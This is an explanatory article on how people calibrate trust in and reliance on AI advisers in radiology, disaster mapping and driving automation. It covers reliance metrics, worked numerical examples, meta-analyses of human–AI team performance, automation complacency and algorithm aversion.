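# Trust between people and AI in disaster relief, medical diagnosis and autonomous systems

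## What does it mean to trust an AI partner the right amount?

Research on trust in automation examines how people decide when to depend on a machine whose workings they cannot fully check. It began with autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controllers, and now includes artificial intelligence (AI) in hospitals, disaster response, vehicles and weapons. A person acts on the AI's output and remains responsible for the result. Ideally, the person follows the AI when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, but this is difficult because a wrong output often looks just like a right one.

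A radiologist is reading a screening mammogram on which software has marked a small white spot. If she recalls the patient for more tests and the spot is harmless, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she dismisses the mark and the spot is cancer, treatment starts late. The day after a hurricane, an emergency manager has a map on which an AI model has used satellite images to colour each building by its likely damage. He has too few crews to check most of the buildings. A driver on a motorway is using partial driving automation (Level 2 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body). The car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and stays responsible.

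All three belong to a human–AI team, in which a person and an AI system each contribute to one decision or task and the person can change the result. According to *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of a 2022 US National Academies report on military teams, researchers generally accept that the person should be in charge. People carry the legal and moral responsibility, and they work better when they stay engaged.

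### Trust and reliance

The field usually defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable, a definition from the review *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004). Both conditions matter because someone who knows exactly what a self-driving car will do next doesn't need to trust it, and neither does someone who loses nothing if it fails.

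Reliance is the act of following an AI's output or leaving a task to it, whatever the person says they feel. Lee and See distinguish this behaviour from trust, which they treat as an attitude. They use a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or even as the act of relying. Lee and See object that this confuses the effect of trust with the effects of workload, self-confidence and other influences on behaviour. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller completely and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it.

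People also rely on machines they don't think highly of. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The aid was right 94% of the time, and these students knew that it could fail and that their gauges could not. In a questionnaire afterwards, they underestimated its accuracy, putting it at about 82%. Yet on the six occasions when the other instruments contradicted the aid's instruction, they followed the aid 3.92 times on average, and almost a quarter of them followed it all six times. An estimate of accuracy is strictly a belief rather than an attitude, but the students relied on the aid more than their low estimate would suggest.

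The gap between trust and dependence also appears outside flight simulators. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found a low average correlation across people. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but turned to AI more often. One did so because nobody else was available at two in the morning. A hospital that surveys its radiologists about their trust in AI therefore learns only a little about what they will do when the AI marks an image incorrectly.

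### When reliance goes wrong

Calibrated trust rises and falls with the AI's reliability in the case at hand. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the machine's capabilities, and distrust when trust falls short of them. They add two properties that a comparison of average trust with average capability would miss. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability; when resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function of the machine or a particular moment.

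Suppose the emergency manager's map is right about 90% of buildings in the town centre and 60% of those under trees on the outskirts, and the two areas have the same number of buildings. If the manager trusts the map at 75% everywhere, his trust matches its average accuracy, but it is too low for every decision about the centre and too high for every decision about the outskirts.

Overreliance means following the AI, or leaving it unwatched, when it is wrong or likely to fail. Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) earlier called these misuse and disuse, and used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a job without due regard for the effect on human performance. Lee and See give examples of both failures. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the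 ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Scoring reliance is a separate problem, because whether an adviser turns out to be right depends partly on luck.

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice too much weight against other evidence, or to stop looking where the system flags nothing. Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person follows an automated instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence. For example, a radiologist might recall a woman because the system marked a spot on her mammogram, even though last year's image shows the same spot unchanged. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, such as a cancer in an unmarked part of the breast.

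Skitka's experiment also measured omissions. Of six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, while students who had never had one missed 0.18. Over all 100 events, however, the students with the aid gave more correct responses, 88.67 against 83.68. People biased by a good aid can still outperform those without one, so simply removing the aid seldom solves the problem.

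Alberdi and colleagues, who studied alerting systems in health care, warn that the word "over-reliance" suggests a cause when only an error has been observed. Managers then respond with training or new procedures, which address only some of the mechanisms behind the error. In what follows, "overreliance" describes what a person did, without implying why.

### Four working arrangements

People have to judge different things depending on the job the AI does. Four arrangements of people and AI recur in medicine, disaster relief and the supervision of vehicles and weapons.

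When the AI is an adviser, it recommends a decision on a case the person can also examine. Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues (2023), in *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, give the example of airport security, where face-recognition software displays "match" or "mismatch" and an agent approves or vetoes the result. The agent must judge whether the result is right, and also whether their own judgment is any better than the software's. Such software is already more accurate than people in many circumstances (Cohen et al., 2023), so a confident veto can overturn a correct result.

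An AI used as a second reader examines the same case separately from the person, and somebody then settles any disagreements. Almost all the judgement lies in deciding whose reading should stand. The arrangement helps only if the person and the AI make different mistakes. The National Academies' *Trusting AI Teammates* (2022), another chapter of the report on military teams, cites research finding that calibrating trust makes no difference when the performance of the two is highly correlated. The errors are then much the same whichever one is followed.

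In triage, the AI decides which cases a person sees, or sees first. The person can't assess cases they never see, so they have to judge the sorting as a whole, including how many serious cases are ranked at the bottom and whether that number is tolerable. An emergency manager who sends crews only to the buildings coloured red on a map is using the map for triage, even if he thinks of it as advice. An error of omission can then happen even when everyone is paying attention.

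In a car with Level 2 automation, the AI operates the car and the driver is the backup. The driver must judge whether the car is about to meet something it cannot handle, early enough to take over. *How Can I Trust You?* (2025) deals with Level 3, at which the car also monitors its surroundings. Reliance at Level 3 means keeping the system on and watching the road less. Watching the road less at Level 2 is overreliance, even when nothing goes wrong. A capable human backup is still valuable. Cohen and colleagues recount that after geese struck both engines of US Airways Flight 1549, the pilots used their automated aids as little as possible and landed by hand on the Hudson River. All 155 people aboard survived.

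A NATO working group, as summarised by the National Academies, listed what a person needs for meaningful control over an AI: freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. The arrangements make different conditions hard to meet. Triage keeps people from knowing about the cases it sets aside, and a backup driver is likely to run short of time. An AI that serves as an adviser or second reader usually leaves the person with both knowledge and time, at least in principle.

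### Teammate or tool?

Researchers disagree about whether to call such a system a teammate. The National Academies' committee favours the word. It defines a team by the interdependence of its members, and argues that a person and an AI can meet this test but a soldier with a helmet and a map cannot. It expects that treating AI as a teammate will lead designers to focus on mutual support and back-up, which matter more as AI systems become more capable. The committee conceded in 2022 that existing systems fell well short of being effective teammates. It also rejected the assumption that teammates must be equal or human. In the search after the 2021 Surfside condominium collapse in Florida, for example, people worked with drones and trained dogs, and the dogs did not need to search the way people do.

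Ben Shneiderman (2021), by contrast, argued in *Human-Centered AI*, a talk to a National Academies workshop, that only humans are legally and morally liable, and that computers are useful for abilities people lack, such as huge databases and superhuman sensors. He prefers to speak of "supertools", "active appliances" such as a pacemaker, and "tele-bots" such as the da Vinci surgical system, whose instruments a surgeon guides from a console. He worries that the word "teammate" may leave users "misled, deceived, and disappointed", as the committee quotes him. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Communications of the ACM, in *Can AI Make the Team*, that even "partner" is a mistake because it treats the AI as human.

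Cohen and colleagues reply that many of these critics confuse how human a system seems to its user with whether the work of user and system is interdependent. This seems right, and it resolves much of the disagreement, since both camps want the person in charge. A designer can plan for close coordination and still present the system to its user as software. But the reply doesn't resolve the critics' practical concern. Cohen and colleagues accept that human-like interaction may lead people to see a teammate, and they find only mixed evidence linking that perception to how well teams decide. Meanwhile, in a survey of 1,261 human-resources and finance managers reported by the magazine *Success*, 31% said that they already framed AI as a teammate or employee. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study in the journal *Human Factors*, observes that adoption of the term has outpaced the evidence. "Team"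 fairly describes how the work fits together, but that is a poor reason to give the software a name and a personality.

### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

Benk and Sokol (2026) raise a more basic objection to the goal itself in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They argue that researchers have stretched trust calibration far beyond the problems it suits. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly says that the left path is shorter and recommends it for that reason. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on wet ground and injures their head. By the usual measures this is a success, because the recommendation was correct and the hiker relied on it.

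Benk and Sokol draw on a distinction from decision theory. In a small-world problem, the possible states and their consequences are known, and the probabilities are known or knowable. In a large-world problem, some of this cannot be known, and the goals may be unclear. They argue that calibration assumes a small world. It requires a way to establish that an output was correct and a standard that stays fixed, even though an AI may change what its user wants. It also takes the options as given, leaving only the question of whether to trust. Yet relying on advice is one of several ways to cope with uncertainty. The hiker could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone more experienced. Benk and Sokol want AI to help people choose between such strategies and work out what the decision is about. They accept calibration for well-defined problems and do not claim that trust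 is irrelevant.

Benk and Sokol also argue that better mathematics alone would not solve calibration. Guo and colleagues proposed in 2024 to use statistical decision theory to measure reliance against the best choice a rational user could make. Benk and Sokol respond that this framework assumes known utilities and an optimal benchmark, so it works only once somebody has settled what the problem is.

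A better reply is that the hiker used a tool that was trustworthy about distance to answer a question about safety. Lee and See's notion of specificity already covers this mistake, in which trust in one function spreads to another that the tool does not perform. Large-world decisions also usually contain small-world questions. A biopsy can show whether the white spot is a cancer, an inspection can show whether a building has collapsed, and the next few seconds can show whether the lane ahead is clear. A person who gets those questions wrong will decide badly, however well they have framed the larger problem. Even the choice between delegating and waiting, which Benk and Sokol put at the centre, depends on knowing how good the delegate is.

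So calibrated trust is still necessary, but it is not sufficient. The National Academies reach a similar position on different grounds, citing experiments in which calibrated trust alone did not improve performance. They add that it can be right to rely on an AI that does a task worse than a person would, if this frees the person for something more important. Benk and Sokol's objection is strongest where no later fact will settle the question. If two flooded districts need the only available helicopter, a manager who trusts an accurate damage map exactly as much as it deserves will know where the water is, but must still decide who should wait.

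## How can one tell whether reliance is well judged, and when does a team beat its members?

A hospital can mistake poor reliance on an AI for good reliance if it simply asks its radiologists whether they trust the AI appropriately or counts how often they go along with it.

### Why trust ratings and agreement rates mislead

Questionnaires measure trust, which is only loosely related to reliance and can even be negatively correlated with it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, participants who reported more trust in the AI followed its advice more often, but differences in trust accounted for only 18% of the variation in agreement. Among people who used the same version of the system, those who reported more trust tended to follow its advice less, though in one of the three versions this correlation was too weak to distinguish from chance. The positive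 overall correlation must therefore come from differences between the versions.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that students often followed an AI assistant they rated poorly. The students discussed questions about science, logic and probability with the assistant. For one group, it argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students learned the right answer after each one. They still adopted its answer to the fifth question 61% of the time, though at the end they rated its reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale. The researchers had picked a fifth question on which each student felt unsure, and they estimated that about 40% of all participants would have switched by chance. Even so, the students followed the assistant more than one would expect from their low opinion of it.

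Even a questionnaire that predicted behaviour perfectly would measure only one level of trust for the whole system, like the emergency manager's 75% for every building on his map.

Counting how often a person agrees with an AI has a different flaw, because the two can agree without the person relying on the AI. Suppose a person and an AI judge the same 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers. The AI alone gets 900 right and the person alone gets 800. Both are right in 750 cases, only the AI in 150, only the person in 50, and neither in the remaining 50. A person who never looks at the AI's output will still agree with it in 800 cases, or 80%, made up of the 750 that both get right and the 50 that both get wrong.

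The problem remains even if the count is split by whether the AI was right. According to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), appropriate reliance is commonly defined as agreeing with the AI when it is correct and disagreeing when it is not. The person who ignores the AI would appear to "accept" 83% of its correct advice (750 of 900) and "reject" half of its wrong advice (50 of 100). Ten of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) took this general approach, which cannot show whether people noticed the AI's errors or their own.

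### Two shares and a worked example

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a measure that leaves out the cases of agreement. The person first decides alone, then sees the AI's advice and decides again. Two shares describe what happens when they disagree and one of them is right:

- A is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, among those where the person was first wrong and the AI right.
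- S is the share of cases in which the person holds firm, among those where the person was first right and the AI wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. In the example, the team keeps the 750 cases that both members get right, gains 150A from good switches and keeps 50S by holding firm:

Team score = 750 + 150A + 50S

With A = 0.6 and S = 0.4, the team scores 750 + 90 + 20 = 860. That beats the person alone but falls 40 short of the AI. With A = 0.9 and S = 0.4 it scores 750 + 135 + 20 = 905, slightly better than the AI. Setting the score above 900 and rearranging gives the condition for beating the AI:

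S > 3(1 − A)

The 3 is the ratio of 150 to 50. Each percentage point by which A falls short of 1 lowers the team's accuracy three times as much as a point lost on S, because there are three times as many cases in which only the AI is right. If A is two-thirds or less, no amount of firmness can make up the difference.

The person who scored 860 has a more basic problem. When the AI contradicts them, they abandon 60% of their correct answers (S = 0.4) and 60% of their wrong ones (A = 0.6). Switching at random 60% of the time could do the same, and the score is a 40–60 mix of the person's 800 and the AI's 900. People tell good advice from bad only if A + S is greater than 1.

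Schemmer and colleagues tested the measure on 200 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. They chose the reviews so that the AI was right on only half. Without explanations, A was about 30% and S about 72%. Participants therefore gave up 28% of their correct answers, almost the same rate at which they gave up wrong ones. The researchers read the high S as evidence that people could recognise wrong advice, but the two rates show that participants were reluctant to switch and barely able to tell when they should. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, A rose to 39% while S stayed at about 69%, so participants distinguished right advice from wrong slightly better. Neither group became significantly more accurate than people working alone.

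Reporting the two shares separately matters because one can change without the other, or they can move in opposite directions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a combined reliance score rose when explanations accompanied the advice, but people did not override wrong advice more often (37.7% with explanations, 40.0% without). In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples raised A and lowered S.

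The formula also assumes that a team never gets a case right when both members first got it wrong, but real teams sometimes do. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with AI teammates. The teams reached the right answer in 5.5% of the cases where neither side had started with it.

### The wrong amount of reliance, or the wrong cases

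A and S still depend on how each decision turned out. But a radiologist who follows an AI that is right in 95% of similar cases, and who has no evidence against its answer, has decided well even if the AI is wrong this time. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information and maximises the expected payoff.

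They were also responding to a contradiction in how researchers diagnose failure. For example, a team whose human member has A = 0.8 and S = 0.2 scores 880, which is worse than the AI alone, so it seems the person should have followed the AI more. But the person lost more cases by accepting wrong advice (40) than by refusing correct advice (30), which looks like overreliance.

Guo and colleagues resolve this by defining the reliance level as the probability of following the AI when it and the human disagree. Their baseline is the score of the better member alone, here 900. Their benchmark is what the rational decision-maker would score by choosing between the two answers in each case. If the available information were good enough to settle every disagreement, the benchmark would be 950, with the AI followed in 150 of the 200 disagreements, or 75%. Choosing between the two answers can therefore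 add at most 50 cases to the baseline.

A further score separates the causes of a shortfall. It is the score a rational decision-maker would get by following the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but choosing in which cases to follow it. The benchmark minus this score is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. This score minus the person's actual score is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between baseline and benchmark so that they can compare experiments. The table gives the undivided losses, as numbers of cases.

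| A | S | AI followed when the two disagree | Team score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 860 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | 880 | 10 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 82.5% | 905 | 15 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 60% | 920 | 30 | 0 |

The people in the top and bottom rows follow the AI equally often, yet their scores differ by 60 cases. A manager who saw only how often people switch could not tell them apart. Urging the person in the top row to trust the AI more in general would not help much either. If they followed it in the ideal 75% of disagreements but still chose the cases blindly, their score would rise only to 875.

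Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and others, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone. The original researchers had suspected that overreliance kept explanations from helping further. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. The benchmark assumed that a rational person could have foreseen each recorded outcome, which inflates the apparent room for improvement. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious version supported the same conclusions.

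In Lai and Tan's earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the rational decision-maker gained little from their opinions. However well the participants judged when to trust the AI, they could not have achieved much complementarity, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

### The model's confidence and the person's trust

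Engineers also use the word "calibrated" for the probabilities that many AI systems report with their answers. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) sort cases into groups and call a model calibrated for that grouping if the probability it assigns to an answer equals the share of cases in the group for which that answer is true. In symbols, f(x) = P(y | Φ(x)), where f(x) is the model's probability for answer y in case x and Φ(x) is the group containing x. Researchers usually group cases by the model's own confidence, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right.

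How useful a calibrated model is depends largely on how finely cases are grouped. If all the women in a screening programme form one group, a model that gives each of them the programme's average rate of cancer is calibrated, but it is useless for telling which women are more likely to have cancer. At the other extreme, each case is its own group and the model gives every case its true probability.

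Even a calibrated model's confidence can mislead someone who has information the model lacks. Suppose an AI gives 100 readings, each with 80% confidence, and 80 are right, so its confidence is calibrated. The radiologist also has last year's images, which the AI was not given. In 70 cases the images fit the AI's reading, and it is right in 68 of them. In the other 30 they count against it, and it is right in only 12. A radiologist who treated the AI as 80% reliable in all 100 cases would be badly calibrated. She should overrule it in the 30 cases where the images count against it, because it is wrong in 18 of them.

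This helps to explain some disappointing experiments. Nalisnick and colleagues cite one study in which people did better when the displayed confidence was skewed away from the true frequencies, and another in which confidence scores helped equally whether or not they were calibrated. They also cite a theoretical account by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez, in which the model's probabilities must also be right at each level of the person's own confidence, because that confidence reflects what only the person knows.

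Disagreements are the hardest test of reliance, and A and S count only those cases. In the quiz tournaments, Gor and colleagues found that when people and their AI teammates disagreed, using the AI's reported confidence to decide who was right worked about as well as chance. A model can still be calibrated on average because it is confident and right about easy cases, where nobody needed its help.

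### When is a check worth making?

Where the model's confidence is sound, it can at least show which outputs deserve a second look. Let q be the chance that an output is wrong, d the chance that a check corrects the error, L the loss if it stands, and c the cost of the check, including any delay. A check pays when

q × d × L > c

Suppose an output has a 2% chance of error, an error causes a loss of 10,000, and a check costs 50 in the same units. If the checker corrects half of the errors, the expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 100, so the check is worthwhile. If the checker corrects only a fifth of them, the benefit falls to 40, which is less than the cost of the check. The check breaks even when the checker corrects a quarter of the errors (d = 0.25).

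The value of d is easy to overestimate. It depends on whether the checker has evidence or skills that the AI lacks, and a tired person looking at the same image may have neither. Even at d = 0.2, checking is worthwhile for any output whose chance of error exceeds 2.5%, so a hospital could check the doubtful readings and accept the rest unchecked. Calibrated confidence can help identify the doubtful readings, provided that q describes the case at hand and not the system's average.

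The rule leaves out the danger that a checker may overturn a correct output. When the AI is rarely wrong, nearly everything the checker sees is correct, so even a small rate of false corrections matters. In the example with d = 0.5, suppose the checker wrongly reverses 1% of correct outputs, and each reversal also costs 10,000. The expected harm is 0.98 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 98, which cancels almost all of the benefit of 100, even before subtracting the cost of the check.

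### What experiments on teams have found

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported how well people, AI and the two together had performed. To combine results from different tasks, they expressed each of the 370 measured effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation.

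On average, the teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two members alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Both results are consistent with the worked example, in which the team's score of 860 is higher than the person's alone but lower than the AI's alone.

The team's performance depended most on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the team did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with comparisons by Cabrera and others, who used the same interface for different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the team 69%. In identifying birds, the AI scored 73%, people 81% and the team 90%.

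Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task may also be better at knowing when to trust themselves. The design of the experiments also offers a simpler reason. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision. If that person is stronger than the AI, they can match the better score by ignoring it, and each correct switch to the AI's answer improves on that score. If the AI is stronger, a person who ignores it gets the worse score and needs to make many correct switches just to catch up.

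The average effect of teaming also varied with the kind of task. It was negative in tasks that required a choice between set options (g = −0.27) and positive in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The positive average is based on only 34 effects and is not clearly above zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

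These results reflect the AI and experimental methods of the early 2020s. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Only ten papers included outcome feedback, which tells participants whether they were right. When participants had both feedback and explanations, teams tended to beat their better member (g = 0.3, though the interval includes zero). When they had explanations without feedback, teams clearly did worse than their better member (g = −0.31). This comparison is between different studies, so some other difference between them might explain the result.

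Jones and colleagues varied whether people received feedback. With feedback, people came to follow a helpful assistant 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without it, they followed the helpful one 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, so they had not learned which to trust. The experiments measured reliance and did not test whether a team could beat its members, and the researchers had told the assistants to argue for assigned answers. The results still strengthen the case that much of the older pessimism is based on people who had no way to learn. They offer little reassurance about jobs where people find out the right answer months later or never.

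### Evidence counted twice

A person can also judge an AI's reliability correctly and still combine its advice badly with their own judgment. Suppose a radiologist and an AI both suspect cancer because of the same white spot. The AI's agreement adds little, because it rests on evidence she has already considered. If she treats it as an independent opinion, she will become more certain than the spot warrants. Economists call this error correlation neglect.

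*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how a person combines their own evidence with an AI's. Each side's evidence is a number whose sign shows which of two answers it favours and whose size shows how strongly. The person weights the two numbers and adds them. The right weights depend on the overlap, which is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. A person who weights the evidence correctly never does worse than either member alone, but one who neglects the overlap can.

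According to the formulas, if a person who is right 80% of the time alone gives the AI's evidence full weight and ignores an overlap of 90%, the team beats both members only when the AI's own accuracy is between about 77% and 81%. With a weaker AI, the person would do better alone, because the double counting outweighs the small amount of new information. A stronger AI would do better without the person. At an overlap of 50%, the upper limit rises to about 86%, and even a weak AI does no harm.

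Calibrated trust can therefore lead to worse decisions than undertrust when a weak AI mostly repeats what people already know. People who give the AI the weight its accuracy seems to deserve count the shared information twice, and giving it too little weight partly offsets that mistake. Kong and colleagues suggest reducing the overlap by training AI to supply what people tend to miss.

They then applied the model to ChatBench, an existing experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with a chatbot. Help from the AI raised accuracy from 61% to 82%. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the team scored 85.1% and the AI alone 88.4%. With a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b, the team and the AI did equally well. Double counting was a minor problem because the estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. The workers' main fault was underreliance,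 since they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

Kong and colleagues simulated a rule for settling disagreements between worker and AI. It chose the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, while the workers did so in 70%. It raised the score to 87.7%, slightly below the AI's score alone. With Llama, the rule did worse than the real workers, who could read the chatbot's reasoning and sometimes see that it was poor.

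Agreement between several sources can lead people to make the same mistake. Teams in the quiz tournaments saw answers from two AI teammates. They passed up correct AI answers in 3.9% of opportunities overall, but in 64.5% when one AI repeated the players' own wrong answer. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Correlation neglect would produce the same pattern, because people would treat two wrong answers with a common cause as independent evidence.

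### When to leave the decision to the AI

*In Search of Verifiability* asks whether people should let an AI that performs at a superhuman level operate alone. On accuracy, the answer depends on how many cases only the person gets right and whether the person can recognise them. Suppose the AI in the worked example improves from 900 to 950 correct cases while the person stays at 800, with both right in 770 cases, only the AI in 180 and only the person in 30. The team now beats the AI only if S > 6(1 − A). The person with A = 0.9 and S = 0.4, who used to improve on the AI's score, now lowers it from 950 to 944 because, although their judgement is no worse, the AI makes fewer errors that they can correct.

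The experimental evidence supports the same conclusion for choices between set options when the AI is clearly the stronger member. Schemmer and colleagues add the limiting case in which the AI's errors are random, with no detectable pattern. The best policy is then to always follow whichever member is better on average, and a human veto adds cost and mistakes.

However, accuracy counts every error equally, and in a hospital some errors do more harm than others. A person who catches few errors may still be worth keeping if those few are missed cancers, even if keeping them means some unnecessary recalls. Evidence favouring the AI must also come from the setting where it will be used. Kong and colleagues warn that their estimates come from online workers answering test questions and may not apply to medicine or hiring.

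Dividing cases among a team's members is often better than giving them all to one member, but it requires knowing in advance where each is stronger. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a system that routes cases to a person or a model needs increasingly detailed knowledge of these strengths as the person's expertise grows. When the person relies on information that the system cannot observe, such as what a doctor knows from long acquaintance with a patient, the system cannot learn where to send the case.

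People who decide for themselves when to let an AI answer do fairly well if they see the results. In one part of the quiz tournaments, AI teammates could answer without consulting anyone, and the players could only decide whether to mute them for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting the AI than they would have by leaving it on. But 73% of the decisions to mute came later than the ideal moment, often after the AI had lost the team points.

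The case for leaving a decision wholly to the AI is strongest when the AI has a better record than the person on the same kind of case, the person has no information that the AI lacks, and neither kind of error is much worse than the other. Matching a traveller's face to a passport photograph comes close to meeting these conditions, since the agent and the software compare the same two pictures. An emergency manager with a damage map, by contrast, may have information the AI lacks, such as residents' phone reports of damage that satellites cannot see.

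## Why do people trust AI too much or too little?

Experiments on human–AI teams have found that people rely on AI both too much and too little. The two mistakes have different causes, but the same system can lead to both, sometimes in the same person.

### Long runs without a failure

People monitoring a machine that almost never fails have little to find, so they start to attend to other things. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, asked 40 people to fly a simple computer flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine looked for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions it caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people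 with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing when it missed a malfunction. Some of them had a routine that was consistently poor, so monotony seems to matter as well as high reliability.

People are also more likely to miss rare targets when they search images without any automation. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that volunteers looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A good AI's errors are rare too, so a radiologist, or a driver whose mind has wandered while the car steers itself, may miss them for the same reason.

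Experience might seem to be the cure, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concludes that experts become complacent too and that simple practice does not overcome it. Part of the reason is arithmetical. Suppose an AI fails with probability p on each use, independently of the other uses. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

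(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 uses without a failure, a person can rule out only failure rates above 1%. A radiologist who reads 50 mammograms a day would need 600 working days without an AI error to rule out rates above one in 10,000. This calculation assumes that she would notice every error and that future cases will resemble past ones. For example, a driver can learn almost nothing about how a car performs in snow from 300 daytime trips on dry roads.

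If an AI fails once in 1,000 uses and many doctors each use it 300 times, about 74% of them will see no failure and will have no reason from experience to be cautious. Most of the other 26% will see exactly one.

### Seeing the AI make a mistake

People who have seen an AI fail may then trust it too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people acted as business-school admissions officers and estimated how high each applicant would rank in the class. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and learned the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants.

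People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both the model's forecasts and their own saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. In the first study, confidence in the model was about 3.1 on a five-point scale among people who had not seen its forecasts and about 2.6 among those who had. Seeing their own larger errors did not reliably lower people's confidence in themselves.

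Some of that loss of confidence was reasonable. The experimenters had told participants that the model was sophisticated, but its forecasts were close enough to earn the bonus less than 20% of the time. Participants who saw it perform made a mistake when they turned instead to a person whose forecasts were even worse. In two further studies, about airline traffic, the model was far more accurate and people lost less confidence in it, but they were still reluctant to use it.

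People avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume that an algorithm, unlike a person, cannot learn from its mistakes, as Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven preregistered studies. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* covers two studies in which patients held the same belief about medical AI. An error gives people more reason to stop using a system if they think it will never be corrected. The belief is outdated for systems that developers retrain, though a hospital may run the same version for years.

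Trust in AI also depends on what people consider normal. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, described a college admissions test in which either an officer or an algorithm missed 16 of 30 students who went on to fail. When participants read that colleges normally used human officers, they rated the algorithm's mistake at 5.01 for seriousness and concern on a six-point scale, and the officer's identical mistake at 4.23. When they read that algorithms were the norm, the ratings were closer, at 4.91 for the algorithm and 4.60 for the officer. Participants were only judging a hypothetical case, but the results suggest that some algorithm aversion is a dislike of whatever is new.

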